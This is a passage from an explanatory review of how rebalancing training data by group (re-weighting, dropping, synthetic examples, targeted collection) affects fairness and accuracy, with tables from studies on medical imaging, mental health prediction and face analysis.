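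| Counting the smaller group's people 99 times | 9,900 and 100 | 50% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The last three training sets all give the groups equal weight, but only the one with new people reduces the error for both groups. Dropping people gives both groups a baseline error of 0.01, but the model must learn 50 slopes from 200 people instead of 10,000. The slope error is 0.25 by the rough k/n formula and 0.34 by the exact one. Dropping people therefore removes the gap between the groups but makes the smaller group's added error 23 times what it was before.

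Counting each person in the smaller group 99 times leaves that group's baseline error at 0.01. It also raises the uncertainty of the slopes to about what it would be with only 500 people in the whole training set, because half of the total weight now falls on those 100 people and their chance peculiarities.

Re-weighting does harm here because both groups have the same slopes, so there is no trade-off between them for it to adjust. It helped group B in the clinic example, where the groups needed different thresholds but had to share one.

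### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticize levelling down, including cases where every group ends up worse off, as when 9,800 people are dropped from the pay data. They object to losses that don't help the disadvantaged group, so the clinic's equally weighted threshold is a different case, because it raises group A's loss but benefits group B.

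They trace levelling down to the habit of measuring fairness only as a difference between groups. By that measure, a model that finds 60% of tumours in both women and men is fairer than one that finds 75% in women and 80% in men, although both sexes are better off with the second. They considered philosophical and legal arguments for accepting such losses and concluded that these can rarely justify levelling down in practice. Accuracy is valuable in itself in medicine, and making one group's care worse does not address the inequality that prompted concern about fairness.

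Their alternative is a *minimum rate constraint*, which sets a minimum rate that every group must meet. With a required true positive rate of 75%, the second model passes and the first fails. This is a better rule for the tumour example, but it isn't enough on its own. A developer can often raise a true positive rate by flagging more people, which also raises the false positive rate. A model that finds 76% of tumours in one group and 95% in another would also pass. Anyone who rebalances a data set should therefore report each group's error rates before and after, along with the gap between groups.

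### Dividing a fixed number of examples

New data is usually expensive, so a developer who can afford n examples has to decide how many should come from each group. Rolf and colleagues derive an answer from their scaling law, in which one part of a group's error is σ_g²·n_g^(−p). If γ_g is group g's share of the population, the allocation that gives the lowest average error over the whole population is

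α_g = (γ_g·σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ (γ_h·σ_h²)^(1/(p+1)),

where the sum runs over all groups h. At the best allocation, moving an example from one group to another cannot lower the average. An extra example from group g lowers it in proportion to γ_g·σ_g²/α_g^(p+1), so this quantity must be the same for every group, and solving for α_g gives the formula.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, both groups are equally hard to learn about, and p = 1. Each group's share of the sample is then proportional to the square root of its population share. The square roots are √0.1 ≈ 0.316 and √0.9 ≈ 0.949, so the smaller group gets 0.316/1.265, or 25% of the sample. The table shows the group-specific part of the error for 1,000 examples with σ² = 1.

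| Shares of the sample | Smaller group's error | Larger group's error | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 0.0100 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 |
| 25% and 75% | 0.0040 | 0.0013 | 0.0016 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

Even a developer who cares only about average error should therefore oversample the smaller group, because a group's first examples reduce its error the most. Training on equal numbers from each group would make their errors equal, but the average error would be higher than with the best allocation. If the smaller group's σ² were four times the larger group's, its best share of the training data would rise to 40%. With p = 0.5 and equal difficulty, its best share would be 19%.

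The formula assumes that p is the same for all groups and that every example costs the same. It ignores the part of the error that depends on the total number of examples, because the allocation does not affect that part.

Rolf and colleagues also prove that a developer can often get a more precise result by giving a group a larger share of the data instead of a large weight. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a model's average loss with each group counting for half, and individual losses have a variance of 1 in both groups. With 950 examples from one group and 50 from the other, the re-weighted estimate has a variance of ¼(1/950 + 1/50) = 0.0053. With 500 from each, the variance is 0.001. Both estimates are right on average, but the first has about five times the variance, and training relies on estimates of this kind.

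Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. For each of the five data sets to which they had fitted their scaling law, they fixed the size of the training set, varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, and repeated the test ten times. The average loss on the photographs of animals and vehicles rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. For skin lesions, it rose when less than 20% of the images came from patients aged 55 or over. Away from these extremes, the average loss changed little, but each group's loss could change considerably, so a developer can often reduce the loss for the worse-served group without raising the average much.

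Re-weighting and worst-group training helped most when one group made up almost none of the data, but even then they helped less than a good allocation of data between groups. Re-weighting made little difference on the student and census data, and it increased the loss on the book reviews. On both image datasets, worst-group training reduced the groups' losses more than re-weighting did.

A developer rarely knows σ² and p in advance, and the shares that Rolf and colleagues recommended from pilot samples of book reviews were unstable, as described earlier. The range was narrower, from 0.02% to 4% for one genre, when the new training set was only as large as the pilot. The recommended shares were meant to minimize the loss for whichever genre did worse, and on average they still did so better than equal or proportional shares, without raising the loss over all reviews. This is probably because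 the model learned a good deal about one genre from reviews of the other, so a badly wrong share did limited damage. The same mistake could do far more harm where the model's performance on a group depends mainly on that group's own examples.

### Dropping and re-weighting in neural networks

Dropping most of the data ruins the pay model, but it has worked surprisingly well for some neural networks. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared simple rebalancing with more elaborate methods on four data sets where models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. They defined groups by combining the label with another attribute, such as hair colour with gender. Their version of re-weighting draws examples from small groups more often during training, which amounts to repeating them. The table gives the accuracy on the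 worst group.

| Method | Celebrities' hair colour | Birds | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Re-weighting groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Dropping examples until groups are equal | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Worst-group training | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

The celebrity photographs include 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men. Cutting all four groups to 1,387 images left 5,548 of the original 162,770, or about 3%, but the worst group's accuracy still rose by six points.

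This result is consistent with the pay example. The networks had already learned general visual features or general English from much larger collections, so they lost little when examples were dropped. Their main fault was probably reliance on a shortcut, such as treating gender as evidence of hair colour, and making the groups equal in size removes the correlation behind it. The main problem was the groups' weights, which dropping examples changes. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also question the advice to "just collect more data", but their experiments don't support this doubt because they never tested the effect of adding photographs of blond men.

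Re-weighting is less effective in large networks because a network with enough parameters can fit every training example almost perfectly, and multiplying a loss of nearly zero by 99 still gives nearly zero. When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, training it without regularization leads to the same final boundary whatever positive weights the examples have. Dropping examples can still move the boundary, because it may remove the examples that determine it. In line with this, when Youbi Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping, the worst group's accuracy fell by an average of 12 points with re-weighting but only 1.5 points with dropping. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on a software library for testing model robustness, cites a 2020 finding that, for very large models, dropping majority examples worked where giving the minority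 more weight failed.

Early stopping also makes re-weighting more like dropping majority examples. The best re-weighted network for the celebrity photographs stopped after three passes and had been trained on only about 44% of the majority's images, so the rest had in effect been dropped.

Later work qualified the recommendation to try dropping data first. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, balanced the labels instead of the groups and trained for longer than usual. On the celebrity photographs and the toxic comments, with repeating or re-weighting, the worst group eventually did no better than it did without balancing. The researchers suspect that the networks had memorized the few examples they saw over and over.

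Dropping examples failed on the bird photographs for a different reason. Most of the birds are land birds, but only 184 of these appear against water. Dropping land birds until they match the water birds in number leaves about 56 of those 184 images, so balancing the labels shrinks an already small group. The same could happen to a hospital that discards healthy patients' records to balance its diagnoses, if few of the healthy patients belong to some minority. LaBonte and colleagues got better results on the birds and the comments by dropping some of the larger class and repeating examples from the smaller one to make up the remaining difference.

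A developer may not need to retrain the whole network. *Last-layer retraining* refits only the final layer, using examples held out from the original training. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why this helps small groups even when the held-out examples seem to be just as imbalanced as the training set. They found that the method helped when the held-out set was better balanced between groups than the training set, but not when the balance was the same. Their tests did not support their initial explanation, which was a difference in how networks represent familiar and new examples. Two popular variants that use no group labels also balanced the groups indirectly, one of them by giving more weight to examples the original network got wrong. This fits the view that these networks already had useful information about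 the small groups but gave it too little influence on the final decision.

Choosing the right weights is difficult because they vary from case to case. The pay model would do best with no extra weight, while the clinic's group B benefits from a lot of it. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) proposes choosing the group weights by optimization instead of fixing them in advance. This often improved both the average accuracy across groups and the accuracy on the worst-performing group, though not for every method and data set.

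### Repeating one group's rare cases

Afrose, Song and colleagues address small groups and rare labels together in *Subpopulation-specific Machine Learning Prognosis for Underrepresented Patients with Double Prioritized Bias Correction*. To predict deaths among patients in their forties, for example, they add copies of the records of those who died. They train 20 models, one for each number of extra copies from 0 to 19, and choose the best one for that age group. They make a separate model for each group this way.

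For breast cancer patients in their forties, the original model identified 58% of those who died within five years. The model trained with repeated records identified 75%. Giving the same records more weight instead, with weights from 1 to 20, raised the figure only to 59%.

The difference is puzzling because repeating a record and multiplying its weight have the same effect on the average loss. Copying records also adds training steps to each pass, so part of the improvement may come from longer training, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of the copies themselves. Copying only deaths also changes the mix of labels within the group, which tends to make the model predict more deaths. For patients under 30, the method lowered the average of the accuracies on deaths and survivors because the model correctly identified fewer survivors.

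Afrose and colleagues also tried training on only one group's records. The resulting models did worse than the original model on almost every measure, as expected from the pay example for a small group that shares most of its patterns with everyone else.

### Training on the worst group's loss

Like re-weighting, worst-group training changes only the weights, but it adjusts them during training. The usual algorithm tracks each group's loss and gives more weight to groups whose loss is currently high. This can work better than fixed weights when the best balance is hard to guess. It beat the simpler methods by more than eight points on the sentence pairs, where the presence of words such as "never" is a misleading clue that affects only a small part of the data. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing was too blunt a correction there.

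The algorithm raises a group's weight when its loss is high, whatever the cause. If women's scans are blurrier than men's, it will keep raising the women's weight even after the model has learned all it can from their scans. This may make predictions for men worse without improving those for women. Like re-weighting, the algorithm also depends on regularization, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss left to compare between groups. Without strong regularization, the worst group's accuracy fell by about ten points in the same tests.

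All of these methods need some examples with known group membership. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose the final model by its average accuracy instead of its worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 points with dropping examples, 15 with worst-group training and 17 with re-weighting. A developer who can record group membership for only a few people should probably record it first for the examples used to choose the final model.

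### Adding synthetic examples

Synthetic data increases a group's weight and the number of different examples, but not the number of real people the data comes from. SMOTE, the simplest widely used method, picks a real example and one of its nearest neighbours with the same label, then places a new example at a random point on the line between them. In the pay data, SMOTE would produce new combinations of features and pay, but the group's baseline would still depend on the same 100 people.

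A generator can add information if it was trained on other data, but it can also repeat the original imbalance. *MedEqualizer* (2025) cites a generator trained on hospital records that produced too few African American patients.

Ma and colleagues analyse a scheme that adds synthetic examples until every combination of group and label is as large as the largest one. With a perfect generator and unlimited data, this is equivalent to re-weighting. With an imperfect generator, the guaranteed reduction in the gap falls by an amount proportional to the square root of the generator's error, so cutting the error to a quarter only halves the loss. The combinations that receive the most synthetic data count most towards this error, and they also have the fewest real examples for the generator to learn from.

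Ma and colleagues therefore propose to choose the amounts adaptively:

1. Start with no synthetic data and measure the model's accuracy and its gap in true positive rates on real examples held out from training.
2. Try adding or removing a batch of synthetic examples in each combination of group and label.
3. Discard any change that lowers accuracy by more than a set limit, such as one percentage point.
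4. Make the remaining change that narrows the gap most, and repeat until no change helps enough.

They tested this in 200 simulations with 5,000 people in group A (2,000 with positive labels) and 4,000 in group B (1,000 with positive labels).

| Method | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No rebalancing | 28.0 points | 61.9% |
| Full balancing by re-weighting | 23.6 points | 73.5% |
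| Full balancing with SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% |
| Adaptive amounts, by re-weighting | 16.7 points | 73.1% |
| Adaptive amounts, with SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% |

Choosing the amounts well mattered more than making new examples with SMOTE. Adaptive amounts narrowed the gap by about seven points compared with full balancing, while switching from re-weighting to SMOTE narrowed it by about two. The large improvement in accuracy was measured on a test set with equal numbers from all four combinations. In a population where negative labels are more common, the model without rebalancing would look better. The adaptive method still left a gap of more than 14 points. When Ma and colleagues made one group extremely small in other simulations, the results of full balancing became unstable.

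With images, a generator has more opportunity to learn from other data. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) adapted a general image generator to produce chest scans for a chosen sex, age group and COVID-19 diagnosis. They made 40,000 synthetic images, 2,000 for each combination, and used them to train classifiers. They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

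| Training data | Average over ten groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Real images with equal numbers per diagnosis | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 58,499 real and 40,000 synthetic images together | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic images first, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The order of training made a large difference. Training on a mix of the synthetic images and only 500 real ones gave a worse classifier than training on the full set of real images, but training on the synthetic images first and then adjusting the classifier on 585 real ones gave a better one. A plausible reason is that training on real images last can correct errors learned from the synthetic ones. Synthetic images with the same imbalance as the real ones worked less well for the first stage, so balancing them seems to have helped.

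Ibrahim and colleagues describe the last result as a hundredfold gain in the efficient use of real data. This is misleading, because they had trained the generator on another 62,829 real images from 644 patients, more than the classifier's real training set. They did not report a classifier trained on both sets of real images, which would show how much the generator contributed. The balance was also less exact than it appears from the counts. A separate classifier recognized the intended sex in about 85% of the synthetic images but the intended age group in only about 35%, where guessing would get 20%. The approach may still help a hospital that can get a generator trained elsewhere but not the patients' scans.

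### Consent, privacy and the EU AI Act

Collecting new data is the only reliable way to add information about a small group, but it also requires the most from the group's members. If a group makes up 1% of a hospital's patients and the hospital wants equal numbers from inside and outside the group, each member is 99 times as likely as any other patient to be asked for data. Rolf and colleagues warn that careless targeted collection can burden a group with surveillance or bypass its consent. Members of a small group are also easier to identify from a few details, so a leak may expose them more.

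More data will not help much if the labels are wrong. If doctors have systematically overlooked a disease in one group, adding more of that group's records will train a model to miss it with greater confidence. Rolf and colleagues suggest that when a group's optimal share of the training data is far larger than its share of the population, this is a warning that the features may suit the group badly, and that improving them may help more than adding people.

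The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the data used to train and test high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as error-free and complete as possible for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used. Providers have to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data. The Act does not require equal group sizes or set a minimum number per group, so a provider could meet the standard with proportional data if the small groups have enough examples.

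Rebalancing by race or religion requires knowing people's race or religion, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive, along with health and sexual orientation. It does not treat sex and age this way. The EU AI Act as adopted lets providers of high-risk systems process this sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it.

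They must also show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. This condition protects privacy, but it can be circular for a small group. To produce realistic patients from that group, a generator usually has to learn from real patients whose group membership is recorded, as the chest scan generator did with sex and age.

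## Experiments that balanced training data by gender or race

To test whether balance helps, a researcher can train a model several times on the same total number of examples, change only each group's share, and test every version on the same people. Keeping the total fixed ensures that a model didn't improve simply because it had more data overall. But a group's number of examples and its weight in training change together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

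A model can get better at diagnosing women as their share of the training data rises, yet still do worse for women than for men when the data include equal numbers of each. The experiments appear to disagree partly because some measured the improvement and others measured the remaining gap.

### Chest X-rays

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained networks to recognize 14 chest diseases from X-rays. Images of women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data. The total number of images was fixed, at 48,568 per split for the main collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Men and women had the same number of images of each disease, so a difference in disease rates could not explain the results. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random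 splits.

Networks trained on only one gender did worse on the other. Even when the smaller group supplied 25% of the training images, its average AUC across all the diseases was significantly lower than when the two groups supplied equal shares. The same tendency appeared with two other network designs and in a second collection, CheXpert, with 27,147 images per split.

Balancing did not make the larger group noticeably worse off. Networks trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on each sex as networks trained on that sex alone. Halving a sex's images from 100% to 50% of the total made no detectable difference, but halving them again to 25% did. Larrazabal and colleagues take this as evidence that diverse data carry extra information. The same pattern could also arise if additional images improve performance less as their number grows.

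The 20 splits all drew on the same 30,805 patients. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on how the patients happened to be split, but it is weaker evidence that the result would hold for patients at other hospitals.

Some of those patients also had far more images than others, up to 184 each. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues therefore used only one image per patient in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023), choosing one that showed the disease where possible. They trained a separate network for each disease on sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, again keeping the total size fixed, and tested it on equal numbers of men and women. They repeated this for ten splits of both the NIH and the CheXpert data.

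The proportion of men and women in the training data affected performance, strongly for some diseases. But imbalance was not the only cause of the gaps, because in most combinations of disease and dataset the larger group did not always do better. For pneumothorax (collapsed lung), networks trained on the NIH images did better on men at every proportion, even when all the training images were of women. In CheXpert, networks did better on women for the same disease.

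These results are compatible with those of Larrazabal and colleagues, who mainly compared performance for the same sex across different training sets. Weng and colleagues point out that the earlier study also includes groups for which performance stayed poor even when the network trained only on that group. Adding images of women to the training data can improve performance for women, but a gap between the sexes may remain even when both are equally represented.

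Other experiments on chest X-rays found little effect. *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* varied the sex ratio in data used to distinguish COVID-19, pneumonia and healthy lungs, and found no significant effect on performance. It concludes that the system was not biased by sex, but a non-significant result is not enough to support that conclusion. As described earlier, Alloula and colleagues found that the proportions of each sex and race barely mattered once a network had been trained on many X-rays.

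Comparisons of existing collections provide only weak evidence that balance helps. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that networks performed better on men than on women in all three collections it examined, with a smaller gap in the two collections that had more equal numbers of men and women. The study did not vary these proportions experimentally, and the collections differ in their hospitals, patients and labels, which could also explain the smaller gap.

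### Organs and skin lesions

*Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex* (2024), by Kate Čevora and colleagues, studied networks that outline organs in abdominal CT scans. It found that a mismatch in age or sex between training and test patients could reduce performance about as much as switching to scans from another data set, but that matching the two populations was not enough to ensure fairness. Alloula and colleagues cite this study and the one by Weng and colleagues for cases in which performance on women's images stayed constant or fell as women's share of the training data rose.

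In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using seven different proportions of men and women in the training data. Each training set had 3,528 images, half of them malignant, with equal numbers of patients above and below 60. The researchers trained the network five times at each proportion, with different random splits, and tested it on equal numbers of men and women.

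| Women's share | Images of women | Images of men | Sex with better results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3,528 | Men |
| 5% | 176 | 3,352 | Men |
| 25% | 882 | 2,646 | Men |
| 50% | 1,764 | 1,764 | About equal |
| 75% | 2,646 | 882 | About equal |
| 95% | 3,352 | 176 | About equal |
| 100% | 3,528 | 0 | Women, by a smaller margin than men at 0% |

Balancing a mostly male training set therefore removed the visible gap. With only 176 images of men, the network did about as well on men as on women, but with only 176 images of women, it did worse on women. The underrepresented sex had the same number and share of images in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

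For skin images, the network performed best on each sex when it trained on that sex alone, whereas for chest X-rays a balanced training set worked just as well. Perhaps additional images help a network more when it has 1,764 skin images than when it has tens of thousands of X-rays.

The results in the table are less precise than they may appear. Overall AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, and Raumanns and colleagues ran no significance tests because they considered the study exploratory. Each test set had 1,264 images, so by a standard formula the gap in AUC between the sexes has a standard error of about 0.024. Averaging over five runs reduces this error, but there could still be a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 in results described as "about equal". When the researchers tested their networks on two outside collections, one of them smartphone photographs from Brazil, overall performance fell and the share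 of each sex in the training data had less influence on the gap.

They also trained one version of the network to predict the patient's sex as well as the diagnosis, and another to learn features that did not reveal sex. Neither change removed the advantage for men when most training images were of men.

Balancing by age was less successful. Raumanns and colleagues trained networks on mostly younger patients, on mostly older patients, and on equal numbers from five age brackets. The networks performed best on patients aged 50 or under every time. The training sets differed in size, with 4,740 images in the younger set, 4,120 in the balanced set and 2,348 in the older set. Performance on older patients might have gained more from their larger share if the older set had not been so much smaller.

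*Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025) compared logistic regression with a neural network, training both on datasets with different proportions of men and women. The proportions made little difference to either model's performance. The network was still significantly more accurate for men, so changing the proportions would not have closed that gap.

Differences in training set size may explain some of the disagreement about skin lesions. Raumanns and colleagues discuss an earlier test of a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly of men. That test showed no significant difference between the sexes. Even if only a quarter of the images were of women, the network would have trained on more than 37,000 images of women, nearly eight times the total number of images in the new study's largest training set.

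### Depression and schizophrenia

Kuzucu and colleagues suggested balancing the COMPAS data by gender but cited an earlier study in which such balancing did not make predictions fairer for women. That study, *Towards Gender Fairness for Mental Health Prediction* (Cheong, Kuzucu and colleagues, 2023), covers three data sets. Its main counterexample is D-Vlog, the collection of YouTube video diaries described earlier.

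About two thirds of D-Vlog's videos show women, so Cheong and colleagues balanced the data by giving men more influence. One method, *mixup*, created artificial examples by blending the features and labels of two real ones. The other gave men's examples more weight. The researchers then favoured women instead. The table shows ratios of men's results to women's, where 1 means equality and values from 0.8 to 1.2 again count as fair.

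| Change to training | Overall accuracy | Rate of positive predictions | True positive rate | Equalized odds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0.92 | 1.09 | 1.84 | 1.09 |
| Artificial examples of men | 66% | 1.02 | 1.25 | 2.13 | 1.19 |
| Artificial examples of women | 65% | 1.01 | 1.24 | 2.09 | 1.21 |
| More weight for men | 65% | 0.95 | 1.18 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| More weight for women | 65% | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.87 | 1.15 |

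All four changes made the rates of positive predictions more equal but moved the other three ratios further from 1, in men's favour. An auditor who looked only at demographic parity would have judged all four to be improvements.

Women were already the larger group and still got worse predictions, so there was little reason to expect that giving men more weight would help women. Favouring women did not help them catch up either, which is more informative. None of the changes added new people to the data, so the experiment shows that these ways of rebalancing failed on D-Vlog, but not whether several hundred more videos of women would have helped.

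The fixed test set was also small, and the ratios are averages over three training runs, reported without error margins. A test set made up of a fifth of the collection, for instance, would have included about 36 depressed men. The standard error of their true positive rate would have been about eight percentage points, enough to change the ratio by about 0.1. The equalized-odds column is hard to interpret because Cheong and colleagues give a single figure without explaining how it combines the rates for depressed people and for others.

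Balancing seemed to work better on Depresjon, a dataset of recordings from wrist-worn activity monitors with 310 days of data from men and 383 from women. Artificial examples raised the ratio of men's accuracy to women's from 0.72 to 0.82 and overall accuracy from 72% to 77%. Re-weighting raised them to 0.80 and 76%. However, both methods made the two sexes' rates of positive predictions less equal. The ratio of those rates went from 0.93 to 1.22 with artificial examples and to 1.16 with re-weighting.

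Balancing the groups probably explains little of the improvement, because men already supplied 45% of the 693 days and only 73 more were needed to make the groups equal. Mixup can also improve a model by making its predictions less confident, whichever group the new examples come from. And the original days came from only 55 people, so a few unusual participants could have produced much of the change.

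The third data set, Psykose, has activity data from people with schizophrenia, with 246 days from men and only 39 from women. Despite this imbalance, the true positive rate for women was 0.92 times the rate for men before any correction. Adding artificial examples raised the ratio to 0.97, and re-weighting raised it to 0.95. Psykose doesn't record the sex of participants without schizophrenia, so the researchers could not compare false positives between men and women.

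### Classifying gender from photographs

Much of the public debate about balanced data began with research on face classification. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* audited three commercial programs that classified people as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The programs misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

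Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions of the same programs for a follow-up audit, *Actionable Auditing*, published in 2019. The error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between 1.5% and 17%. This shows that the large gaps were avoidable, but not whether balancing the training data reduced them, because the companies could also have changed their algorithms and outsiders could not compare the old training sets with the new ones.

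Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*. They built a collection called BalancedFace by combining photographs from two existing collections, FairFace and UTKFace, with others that filled gaps in age and race. BalancedFace is meant to equalize the shares of 189 combinations of age, race and gender. They then trained the same type of network on each collection. The table shows how many women and men each network classified correctly.

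| Group | FairFace, women | FairFace, men | BalancedFace, women | BalancedFace, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 79.2% | 74.7% | 78.5% | 76.0% |
| Black | 65.0% | 75.8% | 72.1% | 73.5% |
| East Asian | 84.5% | 68.2% | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| Indian | 75.5% | 76.1% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 80.7% | 70.3% | 79.0% | 71.5% |

For women, the gap between the best-served and worst-served races shrank from 19.5 points to 8.9. About two thirds of the reduction came from better results for black women and one third from worse results for East Asian women. For men, the gap shrank only from 7.9 points to 6.5, so the paper's headline claim that the gap shrank by more than half is true only for women.

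Part of the improvement for black women came from the network classifying fewer black people as men. Accuracy rose by 7.1 points for black women but fell by 2.3 points for black men. Averaged over the two sexes, accuracy for black people rose by 2.4 points.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Bahiru and colleagues did not hold the total number of images fixed, and they give no error margins. Each collection also supplied its own test images, so some of the differences may reflect easier or harder photographs. They report slightly lower overall accuracy for BalancedFace than for the other two collections.

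A model trained on equal numbers of men and women can still perform badly on faces that don't resemble its training data. *Fairness Without Labels* (Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) began with a network trained on about 47,000 faces, 49.5% of them female. On 2,504 photographs from a collection of mostly East Asian faces, the network classified 97.9% of men correctly but only 48.6% of women.

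Dong and colleagues tried to repair this network without collecting new labels. They had the network predict the gender of people in the FairFace photographs and kept its most confident predictions. They then discarded predictions of the more common gender until the two genders had equal numbers, and trained the network on what remained. Because gender is also the label the network predicts, this balances classes as well as groups.

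| Unlabelled photographs | Men and women correct, without balancing | Men and women correct, with balancing |
|---|---|---|
| All of FairFace | 97.4% and 54.1% | 82.4% and 77.3% |
| Black people only | 99.1% and 43.7% | 96.7% and 52.1% |
| East Asian women only | 88.0% and 74.6% | 90.3% and 44.1% |

On the full FairFace dataset, balancing the guesses cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 43 points to 5. Accuracy fell by 15 points for men and rose by 23 for women, so overall accuracy improved by about four points. On photographs of East Asian women only, balancing did great harm because every guess of "man" was wrong, so keeping equal numbers of both guesses made half of the training labels wrong.

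The results also varied in ways that balance can't explain. The gap was 35 points when the researchers used a smaller part of FairFace that actually had equal numbers of men and women, and balanced the guesses too. These experiments did not hold the amount of training data fixed, and the paper does not report error margins.

Training on labelled photographs from the right population worked far better. The network was trained first on FairFace with its true labels, then on a mixture that included faces from the mostly East Asian collection. It then classified 96.2% of both men and women correctly. Some of the mixture came from the same source as the test photographs, which probably made the task easier. Even so, the comparison supports collecting relevant new examples over rebalancing old ones using guessed labels.

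### Detecting and recognizing faces

Face detection locates faces in a picture without identifying them. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled the perceived sex and ethnicity of faces in 16,256 images and trained a detector with and without particular groups. They kept the number of training images and the test set constant, and averaged the results of three runs.

| Training set | Women's faces found | Men's faces found | Gap |
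|---|---|---|---|
| Both sexes | 76.0% | 73.0% | 3.0 points |
| No women | 74.5% | 73.1% | 1.4 points |
| No men | 78.8% | 71.1% | 7.7 points |

Leaving women's faces out of the training set more than halved the gap, mainly because women lost 1.5 points, while men gained almost nothing. This is an unusually clear case of levelling down, and a developer who chose a training set by its fairness gap alone would choose the one without women's faces.

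The effects are small for such an extreme change. A detector trained without any labelled women's faces still found almost as many women's faces as a detector trained on both sexes. The 1.5-point difference may also be partly due to chance, since there were only three runs and no error margins.

Moussi and colleagues repeated the test for ethnicity, leaving out Asian, black or Indian faces in turn. White people made up about 71% of the labelled data. The detector found 92.0% of Asian faces after training without any, slightly more than when it trained without black or Indian faces. But it found only 83.5% of black faces after training without any, compared with 85.7% when it trained without Asian faces and 86.5% when it trained without Indian faces. All three versions of the detector missed black faces most often, including the two trained on them.

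Experiments in face recognition, which compares faces to establish identity, provide some of the clearest evidence that balanced training data can leave accuracy unequal. In 2020, Vítor Albiero and colleagues published results from 42 training runs that used seven ratios of men to women. Training on equal numbers did not give equal accuracy, and the gap was smallest when the training data contained more men than women. The training sets that minimized the gap did not give the highest accuracy for either sex.

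In 2021, Matthew Gwilliam and colleagues reported that networks trained only on African faces had smaller racial gaps than networks trained on a racially balanced set. Training sets with extra African faces also gave more equal results than balanced ones. A developer who wants equal error rates may therefore need groups of different sizes in the training data, and has to find the right sizes by experiment.

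Large differences between groups have persisted in software that authorities use. In December 2025, the UK government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the program that police used to search their national database of photographs. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of black people. The rate for black women was 9.9%. The tests did not compare training sets, so they do not show how much of the gap more balanced data would remove.

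### Census records

Experiments on census data have mostly changed the number of records or altered existing ones. Chen and colleagues narrowed the gap in false negative rates between men and women by enlarging the training set to 10,000 people. *Retiring Adult* (Frances Ding and colleagues, 2021) used much larger samples and found that more data did not necessarily reduce disparities. The two findings are consistent if the first few thousand records remove most of the error caused by having too few examples. Neither experiment tested equal group shares while keeping the total number of records fixed.

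Zhioua and colleagues started with a training set of 100 men. Adding randomly chosen women widened most fairness gaps, but adding only women with positive labels narrowed them, so the labels of the added women mattered more than their number.

### Results by task

The table leaves out the commercial audits and the census experiments that changed only the amount of data, because they did not isolate the effect of group shares.

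| Task | Attribute | Study | Effect of more equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest diseases | Sex | Larrazabal and colleagues | Helped the smaller group, with no detectable loss for the larger |
| Chest diseases, one image per patient | Sex | Weng and colleagues | Helped for some diseases, but gaps often remained |
| COVID-19 | Sex | *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* | No significant effect |
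| Abdominal organs | Sex and age | *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex* | Shares mattered, but matching populations did not ensure fairness |
| Skin lesions | Sex | Raumanns and colleagues | Removed the visible gap in mostly male data |
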